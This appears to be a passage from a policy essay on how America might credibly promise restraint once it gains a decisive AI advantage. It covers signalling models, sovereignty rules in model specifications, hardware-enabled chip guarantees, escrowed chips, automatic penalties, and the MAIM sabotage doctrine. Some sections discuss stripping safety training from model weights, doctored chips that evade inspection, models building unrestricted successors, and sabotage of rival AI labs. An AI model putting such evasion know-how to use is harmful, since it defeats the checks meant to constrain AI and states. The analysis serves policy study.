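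Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who rated from 0 to 6 how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war. High sunk costs raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27. Low costs made a clear difference only when the country could recover them by carrying out its threat. In that case, the average rose from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with a low cost and 4.95 with a high one. Because these were threats, the experiment can't show that a recoverable deposit would reassure anyone, but it suggests that small gestures of other kinds persuade few people.

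### Finding a large enough penalty

Governments usually commit themselves by making public promises, so that breaking them would damage their reputations. Patell and Guest doubt that this damage could come close to V_D. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country profited. Other governments punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. The United States would still have some reason to keep its promise, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but that reason probably wouldn't be strong enough.

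A record of restraint would make a promise more believable, and America's recent record is poor. Lonergan and Jensen describe the first year of Trump's second term as one of overseas raids and threats to seize land. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he said winning the contest with China would itself help address AI's risks. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that America would oppose "anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence, the official term for AI), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He was objecting to international regulation, not threatening anyone, but a government that rejects outside limits on AI seems unlikely to accept a penalty that foreigners could enforce.

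Reducible costs do not depend on angry voters or on foreign governments keeping their influence. If a third party held valuable American assets and could destroy them after a breach, America would lose something concrete by breaking its promise. The deposit would still have to be worth at least V_D when America was tempted to do so, and no government has much experience with such arrangements. In the game, the leader also forfeits its deposit if the rival attacks first. The argument does not require this, and a sensible agreement would return the deposit after an unprovoked attack.

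America could also try to make trampling impossible instead of only discouraging it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to help with conquest no matter who asked. This would deal with both power shift and type shift, because even an aggressive government with an enormous amount to gain would be unable to trample its rivals. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that America had no other system hidden. Ordinary scientific research by AI could also produce weapons, and a system that refused to help with conquest might still help build a successor that didn't refuse.

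### When an aggressive leader gives itself away

In a pooling equilibrium, the rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions. Patell and Guest find one case in which the two kinds of leader behave differently, so the signal reveals which kind the rival faces. It arises if an aggressive leader also fears holding back, because the rival might then build powerful AI of its own. Let r measure this fear, and suppose that a restrained leader doesn't feel it.

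If r is at least c and the penalty m is at least V_D + c, an aggressive leader will face an attack rather than promise restraint. In the example, r must be at least 20 and m at least 100. An aggressive leader that made the promise would then end up with −20 or worse, whether it kept the promise or broke it (80 minus at least 100). An immediate war would leave it with −20, so it does no better by promising. It therefore stays silent, and the rival attacks.

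In this outcome the rival learns what it wanted to know, but there is a war whenever the leader is aggressive, which makes it worse than the pooling equilibrium, where peace holds with either kind of leader. It also needs a larger penalty. If the aggressive leader's fear is weaker than its dislike of war, both kinds of leader will still make the promise, but the penalty has to cover the fear as well as the prize. With r at 10, m would have to be at least 90.

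Sunk and instalment costs cannot distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one, even when the aggressive leader is afraid, because any cost high enough for an aggressive leader to refuse would also make a restrained leader prefer war.

### If a restrained government turns aggressive

To model type shift, Patell and Guest let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. A rival that waits expects to lose p × V_B, while a rival that attacks loses c, so the rival waits only if p is no more than c/V_B. If c is 20 and V_B is 100, the rival waits only if it thinks the chance that the leader will turn aggressive is 20% or less.

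That is a demanding standard for a democracy that regularly replaces its leaders. Suppose each change of government carried a 10% chance of a lasting turn to aggression. The total chance would be 19% after two changes, just low enough for the rival to wait, and 27% after three, when the rival would attack.

The condition applies only where the penalty no longer deters. A penalty larger than V_D would deter a government that became aggressive later, just as it would have deterred one that was aggressive from the start. But a later government might value dominance more than anyone had expected, or care less about the penalty, and then America's promise would no longer bind it.

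The argument so far has assumed that the rival is sure a decisive advantage is coming. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival could doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether America is on course to get it, and whether America would use it to trample others. They concede that their measures probably could not completely reassure a rival that was sure of all three, but a rival with doubts would be much easier to reassure.

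For example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that America will get one. The overall chance is then 30%. The rival's expected loss from waiting is 30% × p × 100, which is below 20 as long as p is below about 67%. So the rival could think that America would probably turn aggressive and still decide to wait. If it thought a decisive advantage was less than 20% likely, it would wait even if it was certain of American aggression.

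These doubts may not last. If progress in AI raised the chance of a decisive advantage from 30% to 80%, the highest chance of America turning aggressive that a rival could tolerate would fall from 67% to 25%, even if America had done nothing to seem more hostile. America would therefore do better to start building confidence while a decisive advantage still looks unlikely. But the promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up or find another source of strength needs protection only until then.

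### How well the game fits

Patell and Guest's game has one leader, one rival and payoffs that both sides know. Real politics is more complicated, but the complications don't always make restraint harder.

Modest penalties look useless in the game because it has only two kinds of leader, and a penalty of 50 doesn't deter the one that values dominance at 80. But suppose the rival thinks a future American government has a 60% chance of being restrained, a 30% chance of valuing dominance at 40, and a 10% chance of valuing it at 80. With no penalty, the chance of trampling is 40% and the rival attacks. A penalty of 50 deters the government that values dominance at 40, which cuts the chance of trampling to 10%, and the rival waits. This supports Patell and Guest's advice to layer several measures even if none would be enough alone. In practice, the rival would have to guess all these figures,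 and a suspicious rival would put the chance of trampling high.

The "leader" consists of a government and several companies. Patell and Guest concentrate on the government because its armed forces and spies would be the ones to act against a rival, and because it can buy what the companies build. It might also take closer control of the companies later. A rival that already treats the government and the companies as one will consider the executives' statements about victory as well as the president's promises.

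If there are several rivals, the promise has to satisfy the one most willing to attack. A country that expected to lose 5 instead of 20 by attacking would tolerate only a 5% chance of trampling. The same problem arises with a single rival that can choose an attack that does less harm to itself, such as covert sabotage. If the rival expected to lose 2 through sabotage, it would tolerate only a 2% chance, or about 7% if it thought a decisive advantage 30% likely. A promise of restraint may therefore prevent war but not sabotage.

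In the game an attack always works, but a real one might fail. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival could eliminate another country's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or America going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, unless an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the leader, the rival would tolerate twice as high a chance of aggression before attacking, so the limit in the example would rise from 20% to 40%. A rival that also thought a decisive advantage only 30% likely would never find an attack worth the loss of 20.

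China might also take the lead, or come close enough that Washington would want the same promise from Beijing. Patell and Guest leave mutual restraint to later research, but suggest that countries acting together might have stronger ways to bind themselves than one acting alone.

In the game, all the danger also comes at one moment, when the leader gains its advantage. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research institute RAND, doubts that such a moment will come. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. He proposes that America and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that America avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. If progress is that gradual, a rival could see how America used a small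 advantage before it had a large one. This would be better evidence of its intentions than a promise, although a patient aggressor could behave well until it no longer needed to. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and he relies more on resilience.

### Whether restraint is a needless concession

Some Americans will object that their country owes its adversaries no reassurance. Patell and Guest reply that offering it would serve America's own interest, because a war with a near-equal power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They cite the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

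The objection is stronger against policies that shrink the lead. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, warns that by relaxing controls on AI chips, the Trump administration may be sacrificing America's later technological edge for calm relations with Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that a smaller gap makes it more likely that China could use AI to hold the United States at risk. But America could keep every chip control and still promise not to trample China, so neither argument counts against restraint itself.

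How much America would give up by promising restraint depends on its aims. In the game, a restrained leader loses nothing by making a binding promise, so even a small chance of an attack makes the promise worthwhile. An aggressive leader gives up the chance to gain 80. Without the promise, it either gains 80 or is attacked and loses 20, so it benefits from promising only if it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. China has not attacked even though America has made no such promise, so an aggressive American government would probably risk an attack. Since only an aggressive leader gives up much by promising restraint, Americans who object that they would give up too much are giving Beijing a reason to ask for the promise.

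A carelessly worded promise could still concede too much. Patell and Guest draw on the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that deterrence needs both a believable threat against a rival that attacks and a believable promise to spare one that doesn't. If America promised never to endanger the Chinese state, whatever China did, it would give up that threat. The promise would therefore have to lapse if China attacked first.

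They also worry that once America had a way to bind itself, adversaries might press it for promises about much more than survival. Beijing could demand, for instance, that America never use AI to defend Taiwan. America could refuse and still be restrained in Patell and Guest's sense, since defending Taiwan would not require threatening China's survival.

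## Measures that could bind the leader

A promise of restraint needs something to back it up, and Patell and Guest consider about ten measures that might do so. America could adopt several now by changing its laws, its policies and the rules it gives AI systems. These would make trampling a rival slower and more public, but a determined government could undo most of them. The measures that might bind such a government need technology that nobody has built yet.

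### Sovereignty rules for AI models

AI developers write documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and then train the models to comply. Patell and Guest suggest adding a principle of respect for other countries' sovereignty. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A model that held to the principle would refuse to plan a conquest. A president who wanted one would have to plan it without the country's best AI or order someone to remove the principle.

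Anyone who holds a full copy of a model can easily and cheaply undo this kind of training. Patell and Guest would therefore add procedures, including a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, and tight limits on who can use the unrestricted version. None of these would stop a president, but each would involve more people who might object or leak information.

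The Pentagon seems unlikely to adopt a sovereignty rule voluntarily. NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", a standard that leaves little room for a company's own rules. The Pentagon has also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Congress would probably have to impose any sovereignty rule that covered the armed forces.

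The principle would be hard to word, too. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could read "respect for sovereignty" as a ban on helping to defend the island. The principle would also seem to forbid Amodei's idea of using AI to weaken autocracies from within. A narrower rule against helping to destroy or subjugate another state would avoid the first problem and still cover trampling.

### Officials and oversight

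Rivals will also judge a promise by the people who would have to keep it. America could appoint officials who have respected other states' independence throughout their careers, especially to posts that oversee secret weapons. Patell and Guest think this would be weak on its own, because foreigners may not know an official's record and because power can change people. A president can also quickly replace such officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes lawmakers' frustration at what some of them saw as politically motivated firings of top military leaders. The president's own views matter most, and Trump publicly emphasizes staying ahead. He neither threatened nor reassured rivals when he told executives in October, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

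More congressional oversight would make it harder for a president to break the promise alone. Patell and Guest suggest changes to the rules on secret weapons, covert action and war.

| Area | Current rule | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weapons programmes | The defence secretary can waive normal reporting, so that only a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees learn the details | No waivers for programmes that come out of AI |
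| Covert action | The president normally notifies the intelligence committees in advance, but can tell only eight congressional leaders, or explain afterwards "in a timely fashion" | A fixed deadline, and notice to more committees when an operation could amount to a use of force |
| Open use of force | The president reports to Congress within 48 hours and ends hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves | Consultation or approval before a first strike |

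An AI-enabled strike could be over before the 48 hours were up. An earlier reform bill, from 2014, required consultation before any "significant armed conflict", defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A strike carried out by machines in an afternoon might meet neither condition. Presidents have also argued that limited attacks do not need approval, as Barack Obama's administration did over Libya in 2011 and Trump's did over Iran in 2025.

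Requiring the president to consult Congress before a disarming strike would remove some of the surprise that such a strike needs. That would reassure a rival, but presidents would resist the requirement for the same reason. Secret briefings would reassure a rival much less, because it could not see them and would have to trust that members of Congress who heard about a plan to attack it would object.

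Congress has not settled the question even for ordinary wars. A Senate vote to begin debate on the annual defence bill failed in July 2026. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* listed the response to possible new action against Iran among the bill's most contentious issues. Democrats won both chambers that month and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Beijing may doubt that this oversight would outlast the next change of majority.

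### A promise not to strike first

Patell and Guest define a first strike as an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, whether or not it uses nuclear weapons. The president could issue a national security memorandum ruling out such strikes with AI-derived weapons, or the Pentagon could rule them out in its standing rules of engagement. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use weapons from its secret AI programmes only in response to aggression. Such a policy is quick to adopt and constrains America only if it wants to strike first, but the next president could cancel it just as quickly. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American strategists doubt that it would keep its word in a war, and Beijing has no more reason to rely on an American declaration.

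Washington has so far paid more attention to how people control AI weapons than to when the country may use them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would also require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same bill, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. These rules would make an accidental war less likely, but they would not stop a president from deliberately ordering an attack.

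One clause comes closer to a promise of restraint, because it would require autonomous weapons to operate in line with international law and applicable treaties, including the UN Charter and its ban on attacking other states. The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Reed is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so the rules may have another chance if this year's bill fails.

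Patell and Guest see another opportunity in the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in December 2025 to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law. The committee must propose guardrails against misuse, study how people could override AI, and assess what adversaries might do with it. Its duties do not include reassuring those adversaries, and its long list of members omits the under secretary for policy, whom Patell and Guest would send to talk to them. However, the defence secretary can add members, and the committee's findings must go to Congress by 31 January 2027 in a report with a public part. It would be easy to add a sentence to that report ruling out AI-enabled first strikes, although the committee expires at the end of 2027.

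The Pentagon's largest recent move points towards expansion. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. The target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). At the same event Hegseth called for "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come", which a rival could read as describing a decisive strategic advantage. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he also credited "superintelligence" with helping to make cheap precision weapons possible. A foreign analyst might take the administration's loose use of the word literally.

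Drones do not by themselves threaten China's nuclear deterrent, and the Pentagon's new autonomous command, AUTOWARCOM, may not be set up on time. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the command may struggle to get the legislation it needs. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, adds that the start-up money depends on a separate spending bill that may not pass.

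The Pentagon's internal rules also look easier to change than before. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators in May that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. To speed up AI development, Hegseth has set up a team that can waive any requirement not written into law, Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports. Such waivers may be sensible for buying software, but a rival should give little weight to a limit the Pentagon could waive and much more to one that only Congress could repeal.

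### Chips that enforce limits

Computer chips could enforce some limits without relying on anyone's good intentions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, in which the manufacturer would seal each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor. This processor would check every instruction and block work that broke the agreed rules, even if a government stopped cooperating with inspectors.

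Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two promises that such chips could support. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep advancing as long as it did not develop or deploy technology that threatened other states' survival. The sovereignty guarantee is closer to restraint, and the leader would much prefer it.

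It is also much harder to enforce. A treaty can restrict known threats, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. But AI might invent some other way to disarm an enemy, and ruling that out would require monitoring a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think such monitoring might become less absurd if AI running on such chips did most of the research. By then, though, the rival would be far behind and have little leverage left if the guarantee failed. They therefore expect a lagging state to press for a balance of power early, while it can still bargain.

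Under the strictest version of that balance, each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power by refusing to renew the chips' operating licences. China could then impose a serious penalty on the United States before America gained a decisive advantage, but it could also do so in a dispute over tariffs. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this veto rarely and mainly as leverage, and an American president would dislike giving China that leverage.

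Both sides would also have to trust the chips. Observers have long suspected America's National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards, and Chinese engineers would look for something similar. One solution is to put two supervising processors in each box, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if they disagree. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished chips. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 doctored chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would exceed 99%. But they would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a single doctored chip, which might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

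Old or secret chips without the second processor would escape the rules. The technology is also not ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), cited by Patell and Guest, estimates that it might take several years to develop.

### Chips held in a third country

One difficulty with escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit, is deciding when to return it, because an aggressor could wait to get its property back and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest returning it a set number of years after America's AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Alternatively, America could deposit something it can use without ever getting it back, such as AI chips. American companies could run their models over the internet on chips held in another country.

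Suppose America houses chips abroad worth 60 on the scale of the earlier signalling example, in which an aggressive government values dominance at 80. The host country supplies the land, electricity and guards. If America tried to dominate its rival, the host could cut the power within minutes and destroy the chips soon afterwards.

Whether anyone believed this would depend on which country hosted the chips. An ally that depended on American troops might not dare to act. A friend of China might invent a violation to keep the chips, so the agreement should require the host to destroy them rather than confiscate them. Even a neutral host would hesitate, because once America had won, punishing it would not benefit the host and might make the host the next target.

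The host would also have trouble deciding when to act. If it acted on a suspicion, it might punish an America that had kept its word, but if it waited for proof, America might already have won and could take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest propose that the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack, so that America would have to strike its rival and seize the deposit at the same moment. That would be harder than striking the rival alone, but the proposal would help little against a covert attack that nobody could trace for weeks.

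How much the threat would deter America depends on what the chips are used for. If they run ordinary commercial services, losing them lowers America's payoff by 60, but it still gains 80 from dominance. If the attack depends on them, losing them would also spoil most of the attack. The last column of the table assumes that dominance would then be worth only 20.

| Chance that the host destroys the chips | America's expected gain if it plans and runs the attack from home | America's expected gain if the attack needs the chips abroad |
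|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | −40 |
| 75% | 35 | −10 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 |

If an aggressive government runs the attack from home, a deposit of 60 won't deter it even if the host is certain to act. The chips would then have to be worth at least 80, or about 107 if the host were only 75% likely to act. If the attack needs the chips abroad, a deposit of 60 is enough as long as the host is more than two-thirds likely to act.

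An aggressive government would therefore keep its military work at home and send the commercial work abroad. It might not need the foreign chips by the time it attacked, because a finished weapon design stays useful after the computer that produced it is gone. So a rival would need to know what America kept at home as well as what it sent away.

The deposit would also lose value over time, because chips age and a country that AI had made much richer could easily replace them. America could keep adding more, or deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artefacts that Patell and Guest mention. America would also have to accept a security risk. Chinese companies already rent American chips in foreign data centres, and a host outside Washington's control could let them rent the deposited chips too.

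On these figures, chips held abroad would work better as one of several restraints than as a guarantee. If domestic opposition and lost trade already reduced an aggressive government's expected gain by 30, a deposit of chips worth 60 with a reliable host would be enough to deter it.

### Weapons that can only answer an attack

In his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons whose built-in constraints would limit or prevent their use for attack. Defence has traditionally needed weapons that also work for offence, but a weapon that could sense its surroundings might unlock only after an enemy had attacked. The electronic locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, although they restrain individuals and not the government that holds the codes.

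Patell and Guest set demanding conditions. Rivals would have to be sure that the constraints were real, that nobody could remove them, and that America was not building unconstrained replacements. Most of the American arsenal would also have to be constrained, because otherwise America could attack with its unconstrained weapons, perhaps from behind a missile shield that was itself purely defensive.

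Each side would also have reason to trick the weapons' locking system. America could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Both would know this when they negotiated the unlocking rule, so each would push for a test that it secretly knew how to fool. The rule is also hard to define. Aarne and Petrie ask whether a strike on missiles inside enemy territory could ever count as defensive.

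Simple geographical limits would be more practical than limits that depend on who started a conflict, because a machine can determine its location much more easily than it can determine who attacked first. A missile could, for example, disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate against targets there, so America could not apply this limit to its nuclear deterrent without giving the deterrent up. The limit would suit new weapons whose only purpose was to defend a particular area.

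### Automatic penalties

A penalty could also take effect without anyone deciding to impose it, which Patell and Guest call automatic degradation. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. This would solve the problem of a host too frightened of a victorious America to impose the penalty, because the host would not have to act.

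They compare it with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since one permanent member could bring the sanctions back by blocking that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

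The snapback shows that states can agree to a punishment that none of them can easily stop. But governments still had to enforce the sanctions, and the target was much weaker than the countries punishing it. A penalty on a dominant America would have to work against the strongest state in the world, with no help from anyone. America would also want a way to stop the penalty if it were triggered by mistake, but it could use the same override to escape the penalty after a real attack. Without an override, a false alarm could cripple America's defences. Locking the assets for a limited time would reduce the damage from a false alarm, but it would also weaken the penalty.

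A rival might cause such a false alarm on purpose by faking evidence of an American strike shortly before launching its own. Forging convincing signals from several kinds of sensor could be difficult, but the reward would be enormous. No American government is likely to accept that risk while war seems remote. Patell and Guest point out that China may already have a crude manual version of the penalty, because the hacking group Volt Typhoon has gained lasting access to critical American infrastructure.

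### Alarming the rival, and successor systems

Almost any of these measures could reveal to a rival what America expects to build. If Congress suddenly wrote special rules for secret weapons developed with AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest see the same danger in revising the directive on autonomous weapons. They think the benefits probably outweigh it, because a rule change is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage and could just as well mean an ordinary new weapon. Larger measures would reveal more. A government that sent a large part of its chips abroad as a deposit would show that it thought dominance was possible.

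This is a reason to act early and to word the rules broadly. Congress passes new AI provisions in the defence bill every year, so one more would attract less notice now than during a crisis. Michael has also said publicly that the directive needs updating, so adding a ban on first strikes to the expected revision would reveal very little.

A model that refuses to help with conquest could still build a successor that would help, so Patell and Guest consider having each model also refuse to work on any successor without the same rule. Even if this worked 95% of the time in each generation, the rule would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. It would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a rule that nobody could remove would limit that ability.

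Limits built into the chips would last longer, because they would apply to every new model run on those chips, but only until someone built chips without such limits. An automatic penalty could cover this too, by shutting down existing systems if America were caught building unrestricted ones. The penalty would not apply to a secret programme until it was discovered.

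## The case for deterrence by sabotage, and for resilience in its place

A rival does not need to trust America's promises if it can stop America from gaining a decisive advantage, or if it can survive whatever America does with one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on the first possibility. They expect the great powers to disable any project that might give one of them a monopoly on superintelligence, and conclude that no power should seek such a monopoly. Several RAND analysts prefer the second possibility because they think a standing threat of sabotage would make war more likely. They would rather make each country hard to cripple.

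### How mutual sabotage is supposed to deter

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies AI training data. They called the standoff they foresaw Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

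The case for deterrence by sabotage begins with the fear of a decisive strategic advantage. If only one state had AI better than the best human scientists and engineers, it could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them, and its rivals would not trust it to hold back. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the AI was only for peaceful purposes. A state that lost control of its AI would also endanger everyone else, including its allies. Rivals would therefore want to stop a state from building such AI whether or not they expected that state to keep control of it.

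Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would also be able to sabotage an advanced AI project, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, a fragile supply chain, and companies with lax security. A rival could start with covert sabotage and move to open cyberattacks or physical attacks if that failed. A government that expected this would have little reason to start such a project, because it would expect to lose its investment.

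Nuclear powers deter by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible, because the sabotage itself denies the rival what it was building.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the case for deterrence into a prediction and a recommendation, either of which someone could accept without the other. The prediction is that states will threaten or sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and that the leader will back down. The recommendation is that governments should welcome this standoff and make it more stable, because the safest path to superintelligence is for America and China to advance slowly together.

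### Rules for the standoff, and the lead it permits

Without any rules, each government would have to guess what might provoke the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond, starting with mild measures that give the other side a chance to back down. Governments would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also open the data centres to inspection, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot.

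Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not accept such inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could give them one. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that each can verify.

Delaney argues that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose giving AI laboratories the highest level of computer security. If a rival could neither see into a laboratory nor interfere with its computers, it would have to choose between doing nothing and a physical attack. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want laboratories to be tightly secured, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the models.

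MAIM does allow a country to lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for America to stay competitive and to keep advanced chips out of the wrong hands. America could keep building better models, selling them abroad and using them in its armed forces. But it could not safely hand AI research over to a huge fleet of AI systems that designed their own successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion, and distinguish it from today's use of AI to assist human researchers. They think it is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a decisive one.

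The permissible lead has no fixed length in months. A reply defending MAIM, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, explains that a state's security depends on the gap in ability between its AI and its rival's, and that a short gap in time can become a large gap in ability when progress speeds up. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a country seven months ahead has about 1.5 times its rival's ability. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the country 128 times its rival's ability.

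According to the same reply, stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. A leader that accepted this would have to tolerate some theft to avoid something worse. It would also have to give up the most attractive scenario in Anthropic's 2028 paper, at least if the growing lead in that scenario came from self-improving AI.

### The observability problem

MAIM requires each government to recognise a bid for monopoly in time to stop it, without mistaking ordinary work for one. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either America or China could do this reliably. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, America might wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. Or American spies might count the chips correctly but miss a new design that made each chip far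 more useful.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they are an incomplete guide to progress. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it for much less than American companies were spending on their best models, and credited part of the saving to better algorithms, which satellite images cannot show.

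Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it, and that there are many laboratories to watch, some spread over several sites. America has at least a dozen that work on frontier models. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can see a rival's progress can usually steal the work too. Each government would also have reason to understate its progress, and might spread false information to do so.

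Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country watches 20 large foreign projects each year, and one of them is a real bid for monopoly. Its analysts recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the other projects. They will raise an average of 2.8 alarms a year, about two-thirds of them false. If a real bid comes only once in ten years, about 96% of the alarms will be false.

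A government that receives such an alarm can wait for better information or act at once. Arnold fears that each side would feel pressure to act first, knowing the other faces the same choice. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), all at RAND, had raised a similar worry shortly after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. Their paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

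Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other's laboratories and prepare to disrupt them even without MAIM. With no agreed signals or inspections, those states would be more likely to misjudge what they saw and attack too early.

This reply is partly right, since governments would be afraid even if nobody wrote a strategy about their fear, but it supports some parts of MAIM better than others. Hotlines, agreed warnings and inspections would make false alarms rarer whatever else governments did. Keeping sabotage ready, and teaching officials to regard it as legitimate, would make each remaining false alarm more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja want norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" superintelligence projects, which would remove one of the inhibitions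 that now protect both sides from their own mistakes.

Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would answer that nobody will accept inspections without the threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that would rather halt the development of superintelligence altogether, finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, so it would need the inspections to make the threat believable and the threat to get the inspections. The way out would be to threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI. MIRI compares this to blackmail and notes that states have good reason to resist it.

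### No obvious line to cross

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but machines take over AI research from humans gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would clearly be justified in an intelligence recursion, for example if thousands of AI systems were designing the next generation with no human involvement.

MIRI thinks a line drawn there is as late as it could be. The same AI system could write ordinary software one week and conduct AI research the next, so a laboratory could cross the line with very little warning. It could also approach the line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. For example, a laboratory might let AI do 60% of its research, then 70%, then 80%, while a few people still signed off on the results.

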